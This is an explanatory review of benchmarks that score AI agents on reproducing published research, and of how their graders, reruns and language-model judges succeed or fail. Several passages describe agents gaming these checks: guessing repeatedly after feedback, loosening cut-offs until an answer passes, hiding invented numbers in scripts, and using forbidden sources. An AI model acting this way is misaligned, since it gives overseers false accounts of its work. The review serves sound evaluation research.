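These scores don't show how well people would do on the same tasks. The largest study comparing people and AI on this kind of work tested an earlier generation of AI. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for Replication, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some worked with its help, and the rest left the checking to an AI and gave it only minimal guidance.

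The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and both did substantially better than the AI-led teams. Human-only teams also found the most major errors in the papers, while AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams. A journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, appeared in May 2026, but it covers the same experiment, which used tools like ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence about the agents of 2026.

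Later comparisons are more favourable to AI but much smaller. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) covers the reproduction (which its title calls "replication") of a single paper from 1996. A human team spent about 45 hours on it, and an AI system did about as well. The people were slightly more accurate on some demographic variables, and the AI was better on the table with the paper's central finding. The human team also noticed that someone could easily resolve an ambiguity in the paper by picking whichever option matched the published numbers.

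Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment with 20 papers in machine learning and social science. People working with an agent finished in less than half the time of people working alone. The true difference was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit unfinished. Neither of these studies repeated the test in which human-only teams had done best, which was finding major errors in the papers.

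### Why the percentages do not share a scale

The best scores range from 100% on CORE-Bench v1.1 to zero complete successes on PRBench, but they don't show how much harder one kind of task is than another, because the percentages measure different things. CORE-Bench reports a percentage of tasks, RECLAIM a percentage of papers, and Kohler and colleagues' sign test a percentage of coefficients. PRBench's 34% is an average mark.

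Scores can depend as much on whether partial results count as on which benchmark is used. On *PaperBenchX*, the best agent earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks. In RECLAIM's Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 67% of the papers and fully reproduced 27%.

The scores also have different baselines. An agent that always guessed "positive" would get 68% on Kohler and colleagues' sign test, whereas every CORE-Bench task includes a question that can't be guessed. A score of 91% on the sign test is therefore a much weaker result than 91% on CORE-Bench would be.

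The test conditions also vary. ReplicationBench allows six hours per paper, while RECLAIM allows up to 96 GPU hours. ReplicationBench compares numbers by a fixed rule, while PRBench and RECLAIM rely on a language model's judgement. Kohler and colleagues, unlike Salunkhe and colleagues, used only papers that people had already reproduced. Newer results can also come from weaker models. RECLAIM's results, from September 2026, come from weaker models than those Nadgir and colleagues tested three months earlier.

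Comparisons that hold some of these factors constant are more informative. RECLAIM keeps the agents and the scorer the same, and GPT-5.3-Codex was run with the same scaffold on two benchmarks. Both comparisons suggest that agents do much better when they have working code. Neither gives a good estimate of how much better, because the papers with code are not the same papers as those without. A better estimate would require giving a strong agent the same papers with and without their code. The AutoExperiment benchmark came close to this in 2025 by removing parts of the code, but it covered only four papers and the models it tested are now old.

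## What does a match with the published result show?

The easiest way to score an agent is to have a program compare its answer with the published one. The same answer always gets the same score, but the program's designers first have to decide which differences matter. For example, an agent may use a different name for the same gene, round a number, or list the same items in a different order.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, October 2026) is a benchmark for bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data such as measurements of gene activity. It has 97 tasks built from published papers, each a series of linked questions, with 662 questions in all. Answers are checked by 58 deterministic graders, each for one kind of answer.

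### Names and numbers

An exact match is the strictest comparison, and it suits answers that can only be written one way, but genes often have several names. CD274 is also called PD-L1 and B7-H1, so an exact match would reject two of its three correct names. The OmicsBench graders avoid this by looking up genes, organisms and some other biological entities in reference databases. Similarly, when an agent sorts items into groups, one grader ignores the group names and checks only which items the agent put together.

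Designers set a tolerance for numerical answers. An absolute tolerance is a fixed distance from the reference answer, and a relative tolerance is a percentage of it. For the tutoring estimate of 3.4, an absolute tolerance of 0.1 accepts answers from 3.3 to 3.5, and a relative tolerance of 5% accepts 3.23 to 3.57. The choice matters more for small numbers. If the reference answer were 0.02, the same absolute tolerance would accept zero or a negative effect, while the relative tolerance would accept only 0.019 to 0.021.

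A fixed margin can hide a serious mistake. In one task from *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent must report what share of the immune cells in a blood sample belongs to each of five types. The reference answer is 59.0% T cells, 20.3% B cells, 14.8% monocytes, 5.0% natural killer cells and 0.7% dendritic cells, and each share must be within 5 percentage points. An agent that reported 62% T cells, 22% B cells, 16% monocytes and 0% for the other two would pass, even though it missed two of the five types. The designers require every share to be within tolerance so that agents can't ignore rare cells, but an agent can still ignore any type whose share is no larger than the margin.

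Some graders set only a minimum or a maximum. In another scBench task, the agent must work out how much a gene's activity changes when certain cells are exposed to a signalling protein. The reference answer is −1.25 on a logarithmic scale, a fall to about 42% of the original level. Any answer of −1.1 or lower passes, so an agent that reported −10, a fall to about a thousandth, would pass.

### Allowing for random variation

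Some programs give a slightly different result on every run, and a tolerance can be based on how much they vary. The acceptable range in CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues calculated from three runs of each paper's code, is a 95% prediction interval for a further run. The standard formula for such an interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ) and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. Suppose three runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The mean is 0.82, s is 0.01 and t is 4.303, so the interval is

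0.82 ± 4.303 × 0.01 × √(4/3) = 0.82 ± 0.05.

The grader would accept anything from about 0.77 to 0.87, which is five times as wide as the range of the three runs. It is so wide because three runs are weak evidence of how much a result varies. Thirty runs with the same standard deviation would give a range of about 0.80 to 0.84.

The formula has the opposite problem when the runs agree exactly. If all three give 0.8234, s is zero and the interval shrinks to that number. An agent that reported 0.82 would fail unless the scorer separately allowed for rounding. In CORE-Bench, 164 of the 181 questions had answers that didn't vary between runs, although some of those answers are words, such as a chart label.

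Requiring several correct answers also makes a correct rerun more likely to fail. A CORE-Bench task can have up to eight questions, and the agent must answer all of them correctly. If the answers to five questions varied independently between runs, a perfect rerun would land inside all five 95% intervals only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Few tasks can have been affected, because few questions had answers that varied.

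### Lists and columns

Many results in biology are lists, such as the genes that are more active in diseased cells than in healthy ones. Suppose the reference list has ten genes and the agent also returns ten, eight of which are on the reference list. Its recall (the share of the reference genes that it found) and its precision (the share of the genes it returned that are correct) are both 80%. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared genes by the number that appear on either list, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. Whether 0.67 passes depends on the threshold, which is 0.90 by default in scBench but 0.60 in one of its tasks.

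For a column of numbers, a grader can check each value separately or calculate how closely the agent's column correlates with the published one. Ordinary correlation measures whether the two columns rise and fall together and ignores scale. An agent that left amounts in cents when the paper used dollars would get a correlation of 1, even though every number was 100 times too large.

Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) also penalises differences in level and scale:

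CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²).

If the published values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent's are 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the CCC is only 0.57.

### Comparing the outputs of a whole study

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, August 2026) combines these measures to compare entire data files. It has 20 tasks, each based on one biology paper. The agent receives the study's raw data (67 gigabytes on average), a research objective and instructions on methods. It has 24 hours to produce between 4 and 14 files (138 across all tasks), which a program compares with the paper's published files.

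One task is about worms that lack a working copy of a gene. The agent measures the activity of every gene in normal and mutant worms, then lists the genes whose activity at least doubled or halved in both mutant strains. It then compares these changes with changes in small RNAs, molecules that help regulate genes. The task requires 14 files, and the instructions specify the software versions, many of the settings, the cut-offs and the column names.

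To score a table of numbers, the grader matches its rows and columns to the published ones by name. It calculates separate F1 scores for the rows and columns, which fall if the agent omits entries or adds extra ones. It then calculates the CCC for the numbers and multiplies the three scores. The pass mark is 0.80, so a file with scores of 0.95, 1 and 0.90 passes with 0.855, while a file with 0.92 on all three fails with 0.78. The score for a task is the share of its files that pass.

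Koch and colleagues set the pass mark using expert ratings of 25 files produced by one model, GLM 5.2. The experts rated each file from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that any differences left the main biological interpretation intact. The files rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark. The ratings and scores agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But an average is a strange choice for a pass mark, because unless every file the experts accepted scored exactly 0.80, some scored less and would fail.

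The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%. Kimi K3 scored 47%, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored zero. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. In the worst attempts, agents often stopped before finishing or kept repeating a failed command.

Agents averaged 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, compared with about 35% on smaller ones. The number of steps between the raw data and a file had a less regular effect. Agents passed 30% of the files that came directly from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those further along. If errors accumulated with each step, agents would have done best on the first group, so the kind of file probably matters too.

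Formatting also affected the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it used its own names for some required columns, which the grader then treated as missing. When Koch and colleagues excluded the three affected tasks for every model, Opus 5 came second with 45.5%, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 45.8%. They regard the renamed columns as failures to follow instructions, which most of the other models avoided. That is reasonable, but the 41% score therefore understates how well Opus 5 analysed the data.

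Koch and colleagues acknowledge two more basic limitations. First, they have to prescribe the methods, because an agent that chose a different but valid method could produce a different file and fail. The benchmark therefore tests an agent's ability to carry out a plan, but not to make one. Second, the benchmark inherits any errors in the source papers, including badly described methods. This risk may be considerable, since Koch and colleagues cite 16 of the 20 papers as preprints, which researchers post before peer review. To be included, a paper needed public data, at least four usable files and an analysis that looked feasible within the limits. It did not need to have been reproduced, so nobody knows whether a score of 100% is possible.

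### Questions that allow a choice of method

Designers can look for questions that have the same answer whichever reasonable method the agent uses, instead of prescribing one. SpatialBench (Workman, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) took this approach, as did scBench (February 2026), from the same team. SpatialBench covers data on where in a tissue different genes are active, and scBench mostly covers gene activity in individual cells. Each problem gives the agent the data as they stood just before one step of a real analysis, such as removing low-quality cells or identifying cell types.

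The team has three rules for a good problem:

- **The answer must be checkable.** A program has to be able to grade it, so the team rejects questions about, say, "interesting" genes unless they define the word.
- **The conclusion must survive reasonable choices of method.** For example, some plots of cells have coordinates that change with the software version. The team therefore asks about the biological pattern and ignores the coordinates.
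- **There must be no shortcuts.** The agent should have to analyse the data, so the team removes stored results that would reveal the answer and tries to solve each problem from general knowledge alone.

The second rule also affects the tolerances. For scBench, Workman and colleagues ran each analysis with several valid methods and settings to find the range of acceptable answers. They allow more variation when the question gives only a goal than when it names a method. Unlike CORE-Bench's prediction interval, this range accounts for differences between methods, but it covers only the methods the team tried.

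A wider tolerance also makes the test less demanding. In one scBench problem, an agent has to report how many groups a set of blood cells falls into, and any answer within 2 of 12 passes. An agent could group the cells completely differently and still pass by finding 12 groups.

Shortcuts are also hard to rule out. In another problem, the agent uses protein measurements to find the five best markers of natural killer cells, and a list of five passes if it includes CD16 and CD56. Both are textbook markers, so an agent could probably name them without opening the data. Shaked and Nagisetty grouped failed attempts on OmicsBench by cause, and answering from memory accounted for half of the grouped failures of one model, Grok 4.3. They looked only at failures, so their analysis doesn't show how often an answer from memory passed.

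Seven models in a simple scaffold scored between 20% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 38% (Claude Opus 4.5) on SpatialBench's 146 problems. Opus 4.5 scored 48% in Claude Code and 62% in a scaffold made by LatchBio, the company that built the benchmark. Eight models scored between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 53% (Claude Opus 4.6) on scBench's 394 problems. All these models are from early 2026 or earlier, so the scores are probably out of date.

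In scBench, the models scored highest on normalisation (70% on average), a fairly standard step that puts measurements on a common scale. They scored lowest on finding genes whose activity differs between groups of cells (27%). Workman and colleagues attribute such differences to how much scientific judgement each step requires.

Comparing numbers can detect some failures of judgement. Analysts often discard cells in which they detect too few genes. With some of the technologies in SpatialBench, a sensible minimum is between 5 and 20 genes, because the equipment detects few genes in any cell. Most of the models typically used 200, which is common for other kinds of data but would discard good cells here. Opus 4.5 typically used 10, and it scored highest on quality-control problems, at 22% compared with 10% to 17% for the others. Workman and colleagues acknowledge, however, that deterministic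 graders can be brittle and that turning a scientific judgement into a checkable answer sometimes loses important detail.

### Wrong analyses that match and sound ones that don't

A match is good evidence that the agent did the intended calculation if the answer is precise, hard to guess and not available to copy. It is much weaker evidence that the analysis was sound, because a sound analysis can produce an answer further from the reference than a flawed one does.

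In the tutoring study, an agent that keeps the 20 low attenders gets 2.4, a defensible answer that is 1.0 below the reference answer of 3.4. If it also doesn't adjust for the tutored pupils' head start, it gets 4, which overstates the effect but is only 0.6 from the reference. Any symmetric tolerance that accepts 2.4 will therefore also accept 4. A tolerance that is wider below the reference than above it could accept 2.4 and reject 4, but only if the designers already knew that 2.4 was defensible.

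Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose an agent kept the low attenders and accidentally adjusted for reading scores instead of starting maths scores. If the tutored pupils were 2 points ahead in reading, and each reading point went with 0.3 extra points in the final maths test, the estimate would be 4 − (0.3 × 2) = 3.4, which matches the paper exactly even though the agent used the wrong variable.

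Asking for several results makes such coincidences less likely. If a wrong analysis had a one-in-ten chance of matching each of three unrelated numbers, it would match all three only once in a thousand attempts. Results from the same analysis are usually related, so the real benefit is smaller. Intermediate results, which BixBench3 and OmicsBench require, help show where an analysis went wrong. But the more results a task requires, the more likely a sound analysis is to miss at least one.

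How to interpret an answer that doesn't match the published result depends on what the question specified. In OmicsBench, the most common failure was returning far more or far fewer results than the question required. Agents often replaced the stated selection rule with their own, for example by testing only genes they had picked themselves. This was a mistake because the question gave the rule. If the question had left the rule open, some of the same answers might have been reasonable.

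A match also means less if the agent can keep trying until it gets one. Shaked and Nagisetty tested 12 models in three scaffolds. Without feedback, average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1, including partial credit. When agents learned that an answer had scored too low and could try up to three times, the averages ranged from 0.54 to 0.67. Some of the improvement may have come from real corrections, but on multiple-choice questions the agents tended to guess one option after another. An agent could also loosen a cut-off until its list of genes passed. Shaked and Nagisetty therefore treat the gain as an upper limit on how much feedback helps agents recover.

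An answer can match the published result perfectly and still be wrong, because the authors may have made a mistake. If the economist had mislabelled some of the tutored pupils, an agent that noticed and corrected the error would probably fail, while one that copied it would pass. The grader also checks only the submitted answer, so the agent's code is needed to find out whether it calculated the number, remembered it or made it up.

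## What does rerunning the agent's code add?

If an agent submits its code along with its answer, the scorer can run the code to see whether it produces that answer. Some execution checks test only whether the program finishes without an error. The strictest require a record that links every reported number to the computation that produced it.

### Code that runs and code that passes tests

The weakest check is whether the code runs. DeployBench, for example, tests whether a research artifact runs its designated experiment. Getting code to run can be hard, as the early CORE-Bench results showed, but a successful run is little evidence that the analysis is right. A program stops with an error only when the computer can't carry out an instruction. If an agent added the tutored pupils' head start instead of subtracting it, the program would run normally and report an effect of 5 + 1.6 = 6.6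 points, not 3.4.

A unit test, which runs one function on inputs with a known correct output, can catch this mistake. The test might supply a final gap of 5 points, a head start of 2 and a slope of 0.8, and fail any function that doesn't return 3.4. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) uses unit tests in 28 tasks built from 23 papers on language models. The designers remove a function from a paper's code, and the agent rewrites it using the paper, the remaining code and a description of the function's inputs and outputs. An LLM judge also assesses the new code.

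Unit tests cover only the cases their designers thought of. The tutoring study excludes pupils who came to fewer than three sessions. Suppose an agent's function excludes those who came to three or fewer. It would still pass a test with pupils who attended one, two and eight sessions, because none of them attended exactly three.

An equivalence test is more thorough. It runs the agent's function and the authors' function on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The designers don't have to work out the right answers, so they can try thousands of inputs, and some of the invented pupils will have attended three sessions. However, the test treats the authors' code as correct, so an agent that fixed a bug in it would fail.

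Both kinds of test check a program in pieces, so they can miss cases where an agent writes all the functions correctly but applies them to the wrong file or never produces the result.

### Starting again on a clean machine

A stronger check runs the whole analysis from the beginning. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to write all the code for the experiments themselves. This is reproduction with new code, though *PaperBench* calls it replication. The agent must submit a script, reproduce.sh, that runs everything. The scorer then copies the agent's files to a fresh machine, runs the script and logs what happens.

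Rerunning the code on a fresh machine exposes code that works only because of something the agent did earlier, such as installing a package by hand. Only files that the script creates or changes during the rerun count as evidence of a result. If the agent had typed an invented accuracy into a results file, that file would already exist when the script started, so it would not count unless the script changed it.

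An agent could still get around this by writing a script that prints the invented number. The LLM judge reads the script, which should expose the crudest attempts. But the judge doesn't see the other source code when it checks whether a result matches the paper, so a number hidden in a program the script calls might pass. The judge does read that code for other requirements, which makes the trick riskier but still possible.

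A rerun also can't show where the code came from, because copied code would work at least as well as code the agent wrote itself. PaperBench agents could browse the internet but were not allowed to use the original authors' code or other people's reproductions. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

The agents' scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took 5.5 minutes on average. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs at least several days of work to reproduce one of these papers. An expert's working time isn't directly comparable to a script's running time, but such short runs suggest that many agents submitted only a small part of the experiments. The best agent of early 2025 scored 21%, including partial credit.

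Running experiments is expensive, so Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev. It skips the rerun, and the judge only reads the code to check whether it appears to implement the paper's methods. This reduces the cost of grading a submission from about $66 to $10 and removes the need for a powerful graphics processor.

The cheaper Code-Dev scores are a poor guide to the full scores. For OpenAI's o1, the correlation between them was 0.48, so differences in Code-Dev scores accounted for only about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in full scores. This correlation is low, especially since the full benchmark also gives credit for code that looks correct. The estimate comes from one model that is now old, and some of the mismatch may be chance. Still, the result supports Starace and colleagues' view that nobody can fully establish whether code is correct without running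 it.

Code-Dev scores are also higher than scores on the full benchmark. The 43.4% that o1 scored on Code-Dev corresponds to about 25% on the full benchmark, according to the line Starace and colleagues fitted to its scores. Someone who saw only the Code-Dev score could easily overestimate how much of a paper the agent had reproduced.

### Tracing each number to a computation

*PaperBenchX* (October 2026) requires evidence for each result in addition to a clean rerun. Its 93 tasks use ten scientific software environments, including programs that simulate antennas, optical chips and molecules. Agents have 4 to 72 hours per task, with a median of 7.

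After the agent submits its work, the scorer deletes all the output, restores the submitted code in a clean environment, cuts off the network and reruns the workflow. It then locks the new output against changes. The scorer can use the agent's report to decide where to look, but doesn't count it as evidence.

An agent needs the solver's record to support a claim that a simulation has settled on a stable answer, and it needs the raw output and the analysis that produced the value to support a reported measurement. In one public task, the agent simulates how a layered grating reflects light, once without slots and then with slots of four widths. It must keep the raw spectra, the solver's logs and the results of repeating the calculation at finer resolution. If it can't identify a feature it is looking for, it must report that feature as unresolved and may not fill in the paper's value.

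RECLAIM's auditor also traces numbers to commands, but it relies on what the agent's original run left behind. PaperBenchX traces them through a rerun that the scorer controls. This guards against altered logs and old output, but it can be slow. In UniPat AI's 12 public tasks, the time limit for replaying and checking a submission ranges from 5 to 73 hours.

Experts divided the 93 tasks into 3,168 separately scored items of three kinds. Modelling items cover the physical system and its settings, execution items cover whether the software ran properly, and validation items cover whether the results support the paper's claim. Programs check details such as units and tolerances. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the items that need interpretation, although it is also one of the ten models tested. A full reproduction must earn more than 90% of the weighted credit, so it can still contain some mistakes.

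The table gives the results for five of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Modelling | Execution | Validation | Fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 69% | 53% | 14% |
| Fable 5.1 | 71% | 70% | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 71% | 45% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 67% | 48% | 8% |
| HY3 | 37% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| Average of all ten | 63% | 62% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 tasks (13.98%). Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks, and its scores include Opus 5's work on those. The averages were 62.73% for modelling, 61.83% for execution and 42.91% for validation.

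Of the 930 attempts, 80 were full reproductions. These covered 22 tasks, and no model fully reproduced any of the other 71. Those 71 tasks are unlikely to be impossible, because an expert's solution to every task had run within the computing limits. Average scores varied by subject, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for materials science.

Good scores for modelling and execution did not guarantee success either. The agent earned at least 80% on both in 304 attempts, but only 53 of these (17%) were full reproductions. A benchmark that checked only whether the model looked right and the software ran would have accepted many of the other 251.

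An early modelling mistake can make an agent's final numbers wrong and lose it validation credit, so the low validation scores don't necessarily mean that agents are bad at checking their results. In one task, agents simulated a device that passes light between an optical fibre and a chip and is meant to work for both polarisations. GPT-6 Astra completed every required simulation and earned full execution credit. But in one simulation it calculated a coupling of only 0.0474 for one polarisation, and it earned 41.9% for validation. Kimi K3 had the highest modelling score on this task, at 83.6%, but some of its output was "not a number", the value a program returns when a calculation breaks down.

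Taking more turns did not reliably raise scores. On a task about a smartphone antenna, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 1,024 turns and scored 15.3%, while GPT-6 Astra took 187 and scored 43.5%. UniPat AI suggests that long runs may reflect repeated trial and error, or continued work on a model that was wrong from the start.

### A perfect replay of the wrong simulation

A replay repeats the agent's mistakes along with everything else. Suppose a paper reports the lowest note of a half-metre pipe with both ends open. If sound travels at 343 metres per second, the simple formula gives a frequency of

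343 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 343 hertz.

A simulation of the pipe has to specify what happens at each end. Physicists call these specifications boundary conditions. If the agent closes one end by mistake, the formula becomes

343 ÷ (4 × 0.5) = 171.5 hertz.

The program runs without errors and gives 171.5 on every replay, because it correctly simulates a different pipe.

An agent can also stop refining its simulation too early. The simulation divides the pipe into segments, and shorter segments give a more accurate answer. With both ends open, a standard method gives 309 hertz for two segments, 334 for four, 341 for eight and 342 for sixteen. The simulation has converged when adding more segments hardly changes the answer. If an agent used only two segments and reported 309 hertz, rerunning its code would give the same number and wouldn't reveal the error.

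A scorer that requires a convergence record would catch the second mistake, because the answer changes a lot when the number of segments doubles. It would not catch the first, because the simulation of the half-closed pipe also converges, but to 171.5.

Comparing the answer with the published 343 would catch both, unless a second mistake cancelled the first. If the agent closed one end and entered half the length, it would get 343 ÷ (4 × 0.25) = 343. This simulation would replay perfectly, converge and match the paper. To reject it, the scorer would have to check the pipe's length and ends directly, which is the purpose of PaperBenchX's modelling items. The replay makes this check possible by showing which model ran, but someone still has to know the right model.

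The smartphone antenna task shows the problem. Opus 5's simulations converged, and each divided the antenna into more than half a million cells. GPT-6 Astra's simulations also replayed in the proper software. Both agents reproduced some secondary results, but neither reproduced the main one, how little of the signal the antenna reflects at its operating frequency. GPT-6 Astra had listed a critical length in its program without using it in the model, and rerunning the program would repeat the omission.

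A replay shows only that the same instructions produce the same kind of output again. A Chinese news article about the benchmark, 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), likens the replay to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. That comparison is too generous, because Lean checks that each step of a proof follows logically from earlier ones.

### Competing with the authors' code

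In some fields, a scorer doesn't need a published answer because it can run both the agent's code and the authors' code and measure which performs better. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, security and robotics. In all but one task, the agent gets the code released with a paper, minus the part that implements the paper's contribution, and tries to write a replacement that performs better than the deleted part.

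One task involves a method that speeds up video generation by calculating some parts exactly and estimating the rest. To pass, the agent's version must run in at most 96% of the original's time, and its results on three measures of image quality must stay within set margins of the original's. *NatureBench* compares agents with the score reported in the paper. A reported running time would be little use for the video task, because it depends on the authors' hardware. Mang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the original code themselves.

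The agent has five hours and can submit any number of versions. After each one, it receives a score on a development set of test cases, but it can't see the scoring program or the original code, and it has no internet access. It then chooses one version for the final test, which includes cases it has never seen. A model may still remember the original code from its training data, but an exact copy would fail because the agent's version has to outperform the original.

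Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, with one attempt per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the tasks, and 16 tasks had no passing attempt from any agent. To pass, the agent's code must meet the target on every measure and every unseen test case. Most of the attempts that beat the authors' code on the combined score missed the target on at least one measure or test case, which an average would have hidden.

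This method works only when "better" can be measured, as with speed or memory use. An agent that estimated the effect of tutoring at 6 points would not have beaten the economist's estimate of 3.4, because a larger estimate isn't necessarily better. A pass also doesn't show that the agent rediscovered the paper's idea, since any approach that meets the targets passes.

Even when performance is the right thing to measure, the score may not reflect what is interesting about a solution. In one task, a user looks up an entry in a database without revealing to the server which entry it is. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced many of the values in each reply with two checksums, which made the messages much smaller. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher, though it reduced message size far less. Mang and colleagues noticed Muse Wonder's idea only when they read the code.

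## How far can rubric grading by a language model be trusted?

Judging whether an agent ran the right analysis is slow. Starace and colleagues found while building PaperBench that an expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a machine-learning paper. They therefore split each paper into small requirements and had a language model check them one at a time.

### From 8,316 requirements to one score

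Each of the 20 papers in PaperBench has its own rubric, which the agent never sees. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes, and ended up with 8,316 requirements in total.

There are three kinds of requirement:

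- **Code development** (3,674 requirements): the agent's code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- **Execution** (4,076): a particular step ran when the scorer reran the agent's script.
- **Result match** (566): the output of that rerun agrees with a result in the paper.

The judge scores each requirement 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if not. The rubric is a tree, with related requirements on the same branch. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the top is the score for the paper.

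A small rubric for the tutoring study illustrates the scoring arithmetic. Agent A keeps the pupils with low attendance and reports an effect of 2.4 points. Agent B drops those pupils but ignores the tutored pupils' head start, and reports an effect of 5 points.

| Branch (weight) | Requirement (weight) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (1) | Drops pupils who missed the final test (1) | 1 | 1 |
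| Data (1) | Drops tutored pupils with under three sessions (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Regression (2) | Code adjusts for starting scores (2) | 1 | 0 |
| Regression (2) | Script ran and recorded an estimate (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Result (1) | Estimate is 3.4 points (1) | 0 | 0 |

Agent A scores 0.5 for data, 1 for regression and 0 for the result, so its total is

(1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 62.5%.

Agent B scores 1, 0.33 and 0, which gives it 42%. A grader that compared only the final numbers would have failed both agents. Under the rubric, both get some credit, and A, the only one with a defensible analysis, scores higher.

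But this ranking depends on the weights. If the data branch had a weight of 2 and the regression branch a weight of 1, A would score 50% and B 58%.

Starace and colleagues weight each part of their rubrics by its importance to the paper, regardless of difficulty. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) uses difficulty instead in its reproduction test, where hard subtasks count three times as much as easy ones. Both choices are reasonable, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid. A small difference between two agents' scores may therefore be due more to the choice of weights than to the agents' abilities.

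### The 2025 scores

In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Sonnet scored 35.4% on code development, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on matching results, so nearly all its credit came from code that looked right to the judge, not from reproducing results. The order of the top two models depended on the scaffold. When the team stopped agents from finishing early and told them to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% and Sonnet fell to 16.1%.

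Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had, or were working towards, a PhD in machine learning. They had three people attempt each of four papers, with AI assistants allowed. On the three papers with a complete comparison, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. The best human attempts scored only 8.9% on matching results, so 100% would be an unrealistic standard for two days' work.

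The website LLM Stats lists a later PaperBench score of 63.5%, for Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That would be a large improvement over these results if it comes from the full benchmark and not from Code-Dev, the cheaper version on which scores are much higher. OpenAI was still using PaperBench in December 2025, as one of its tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.2.

### Testing the judge

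Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to find out how good their judge was. It contains partial reproductions of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the papers' original code. Human graders marked every requirement, and the team compared the judge's decisions with the human ones.

The judge grades one requirement at a time. It reads the paper, some of the preceding requirements and the relevant files. If the agent's code is too long to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten, so it can miss evidence in the others.

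Using o3-mini, the judge had an F1 of 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission. Marking requirements at random would have given an F1 of 0.49. Using the larger o1, the judge scored 0.84 but cost $830 per submission. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would cost $1,200, so the cheaper judge makes large-scale testing affordable.

The o3-mini judge was less reliable on code development than the overall figure suggests. Its F1 was 0.72 there, compared with 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on matching results. Code development requirements had also earned the agents nearly all their credit. Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress, which seems fair when the differences between agents are large but less so when they are small.

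Splitting the grading into small requirements seems to help. For one submission, the team also had the judge score larger parts of the rubric at once. The submission got 93% when the judge gave it a single overall score, 48% when the rubric was split into nine parts, 30% with 30 parts, and 25% with all 361 requirements. If the 25% is roughly right, the single overall score was far too high.

The question matters at least as much as the model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had an F1 of only 0.59 on JudgeEval. But the same model did well for Zheng and Hsu, recovering 8 of the 10 matching answers that their better strict grader had missed. It only had to find the agent's final answer and compare it with the reference. (One person supplied all the labels and could see the automatic grades while first sorting the answers, which may have made the graders look slightly better than they were.)

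Even for this simple job, the graders sometimes needed the agent to shorten its answer. In 98 of the 153 tasks, Zheng and Hsu's software sent the agent at least one follow-up message asking for the number alone. Without those messages, the graders would have accepted 25 answers instead of 70, mostly because they couldn't find the answer in the agent's wordy first response.

*An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) also found that an agent agreed with people more on simple checks than on scientific judgement. The agent graded the folders of code and data that accompany papers. Its verdicts matched people's on 84.6% of the criteria about code and software setup, but on only 38.0% of those about experimental rigour.

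### Why the errors need not average out

Even with hundreds of requirements per paper, the judge's mistakes cancel out only if it wrongly accepts about as many requirements as it wrongly rejects. When an agent has met few requirements, the judge has many chances to accept one wrongly and few to reject one wrongly. The reverse is true for an agent that has met most of them.

As an illustration, suppose that all requirements have equal weight, and that the judge is right about 83% of the requirements an agent has met and 83% of those it has not. If the agent has really met a share p of them, its expected score is

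0.83 × p + 0.17 × (1 − p) = 0.17 + 0.66 × p.

| True score | Expected score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 30% |
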